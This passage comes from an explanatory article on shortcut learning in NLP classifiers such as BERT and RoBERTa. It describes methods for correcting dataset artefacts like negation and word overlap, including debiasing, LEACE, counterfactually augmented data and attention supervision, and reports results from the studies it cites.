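For a pair with "not" in the invented dataset, the small model would give contradiction a probability of 0.8 and each of the other labels 0.1. If the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3, the normalised product is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for a contradiction and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, for an entailment, so the main model has little left to learn from the contradiction. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, and at test time the main model makes predictions without the small one. The best version also weighted examples by how rare their group was. In the invented dataset, such weights could make the 30 entailments with "not" count as much as the 240 contradictions.

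With this method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points on HANS. Uncorrected RoBERTa was already about nine points more accurate there than corrected BERT, so choosing a better pre-trained model helped more than the correction. Choosing RoBERTa did not help on the comments, where its worst-group accuracy before correction was three points lower than BERT's.

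Another method, LEACE, removes the directions associated with the verified rules from the model's internal representations. This lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. Word overlap and negation are artefacts in that dataset, but a reader also needs them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so erasing everything connected with them removes useful information along with the artefacts.

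### Correcting for cues the model did not use

UNMASK's test with edited inputs found no shortcuts among the opinion words in IMDb film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava corrected the training for eight of these patterns anyway, to see what happens when someone skips that test and relies on the count alone. The table shows accuracy on IMDb and on three other sentiment datasets:

| Method | IMDb | SST-2 (films) | Yelp (restaurants) | TweetEval (tweets) |
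|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Retrained classifier, balanced groups | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
| LEACE | 72.2% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 62.8% |

The balanced groups slightly improved performance on one dataset and reduced it on the others. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the overall effect as neutral to negative. They used one model and one seed, so the small changes are uncertain.

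The result supports testing the model before changing the data, but the 20-point loss with LEACE on IMDb suggests that BERT did use the opinion words and that UNMASK's edits did not reveal this. Since these words are legitimate evidence, suppressing them has little benefit.

In a second, more relevant comparison, leaving out the interjection rule, which had failed the stricter test on BERT, raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 70.7% to 71.8%. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

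### When counterexamples strengthen the artefact

Counterfactually augmented data are training examples that someone has edited just enough to change the correct label. Edits used to test a model, by contrast, keep the label. Training on both the original and edited texts is meant to teach the model which words change the label.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied edits that crowd workers had made to SNLI, an older dataset much like MNLI. Their work did not begin from attention. In one example, the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis that they are eating something is an entailment. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. A model trained on many such pairs learns to compare verbs. Because the number of children is the same in both versions, the model may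 learn to ignore it and miss the mismatch when another hypothesis mentions three children.

They proved this for a linear model. Let the vector $\mu_r$, with length 1, describe how strongly the legitimate features go with the label, and let the edits change only some of these features, $\mu_{r1}$. If the artefact is as strong as all the legitimate features together, adding the edited examples makes the model worse on data without the artefact whenever

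$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.767$$

So if the edits cover less than about three quarters of the legitimate signal, measured in this way, ordinary data are better.

RoBERTa behaved similarly. Joshi and He trained it on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them edited, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. When the edits only inserted words, the model scored higher than the baseline on other insertions (79% against 75%) but lower on edits that add or remove a negation (55% against 69%). Models trained on more kinds of edit did better on MNLI, even with the same total number of examples.

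The edited data also made the negation artefact worse, because the crowd workers' edits raised the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word. If workers added "not" to 100 entailments in the invented dataset to make new contradictions, 340 of the 400 pairs containing the word would be contradictions, and the share would rise from 80% to 85%. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Models trained on either kind of data were right on less than 10% of the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails.

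Adding human-edited examples to a training set can raise accuracy, but they may be no more useful than the same amount of ordinary data. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that adding human edits to the original examples raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 54.3% to 63.5% and RoBERTa's from 67.9% to 71.0%. But the edits also made the training set larger. When Joshi and He compared sets of equal size, BERT did about equally well with edits (60.2%) and without them (59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse with edits (70.0%) than without (73.8%). The edited data had an advantage only below about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) also found no benefit over a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes less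 robustness on difficult examples.

Later methods use language models to write the new examples, which is intended to avoid these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses GPT-2 to rewrite reviews more freely, and finds that the rewrites are better training data for sentiment classification than minimal edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that variety matters.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) starts from word pairs that are strongly associated with a label. A language model then edits the premise until the label changes. Keeping the hypothesis unchanged prevents the model from simply inserting "not" into it, and each suspect word pair ends up appearing under two conflicting labels.

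Jaimes aims for a probability of about 0.5 for a label given the phrase. With three labels, that reduces the artefact without removing it. Suppose all 300 pairs with "not" in the invented dataset have the word in the hypothesis, and each gets a partner that also contains "not" but has a different label. The 240 contradictions then get partners that are not contradictions. If the other 60 pairs all get contradictions as partners, 300 of the 600 pairs with "not" are contradictions, or 50%, compared with 32% of the whole dataset. If those 60 get entailment or neutral partners instead, the share is 40%. The count therefore needs to be repeated after every repair.

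### Correcting attention instead of the data

Another option is to train a model that attends to the wrong words to attend to the right ones. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei did this in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), using about 550,000 SNLI pairs for which people had explained the label or highlighted the important words. They did not use attention to find an artefact, and they left the data unchanged. With this method, 240 of the 300 pairs with "not" in the invented dataset would still be contradictions.

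For each pair, the marked words receive equal shares of a target distribution d, and all other tokens receive zero. An added penalty compares this target with the [CLS] row of H heads in the last layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{NLI}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

If people marked four tokens, each has a target of 0.25. A head that gives 0.8 to a separator and 0.05 to each of the four has a penalty of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2², or 0.80. Stacey and colleagues got the best results by supervising only three of BERT's 12 heads in that layer. They averaged accuracy over 25 seeds:

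| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| MNLI, new genres | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| ANLI, deliberately difficult pairs | 31.8% | 31.4% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% |

Unlike many corrections, this one did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. The content of the explanations also mattered. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.5%, below that of standard BERT.

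Attention changed far more than accuracy did. In the last layer, the share of [CLS] attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. A person comparing the two models' attention maps would probably prefer the supervised model, but its accuracy on HANS was still only eight points above chance.

An example from HANS shows why attention that looks more like a person's may not help. In both "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", a person would mark "doctor", "paid" and "actor". A model that follows the overlap rule can attend to exactly these words and still wrongly answer "entailment", because the right answer depends on who paid whom, which the highlighted words alone don't show.

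A single-word shortcut could also survive. Suppose the penalty moves attention in the three supervised heads from "not" to "sleep". The other nine heads in the layer can still attend to "not", and the representation of "sleep" can already contain information from "not" through attention in an earlier layer. As in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the penalty constrains the attention weights but not the information that reaches the classifier.

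A model may also encode the shortcut in a word's own representation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative and every one containing "book" was positive. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "disappointing" and "flawed".

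To measure this shift, Chew and colleagues had a classifier trained on unfiltered reviews rate the 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning. Its predicted probabilities changed by an average of 67 percentage points for "movie", but by only 0.1 when the fine-tuning data were unfiltered. If fine-tuning has already made "movie" resemble a negative word, even a modest attention weight on it could affect the prediction. They did not test this with attention, so the connection is an inference.

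Their own correction keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pre-trained one. Penalising changes in the model's weights reduced the shift for "movie" from 67 points to about 5, and penalising changes in the token representations instead reduced it to about 2. They report that accuracy on data without the artefact then almost matched accuracy on data with it.

Human highlights may be most useful when there are few training examples. In the master's thesis *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) trained BERT's attention to match words that people had marked in reviews and in texts expressing emotions. Attention moved closer to the marked words, and out-of-distribution performance improved substantially when there was little training data. With so few examples, it is hard to tell an accidental pattern from a real one, and the highlights add information that the labels don't contain.
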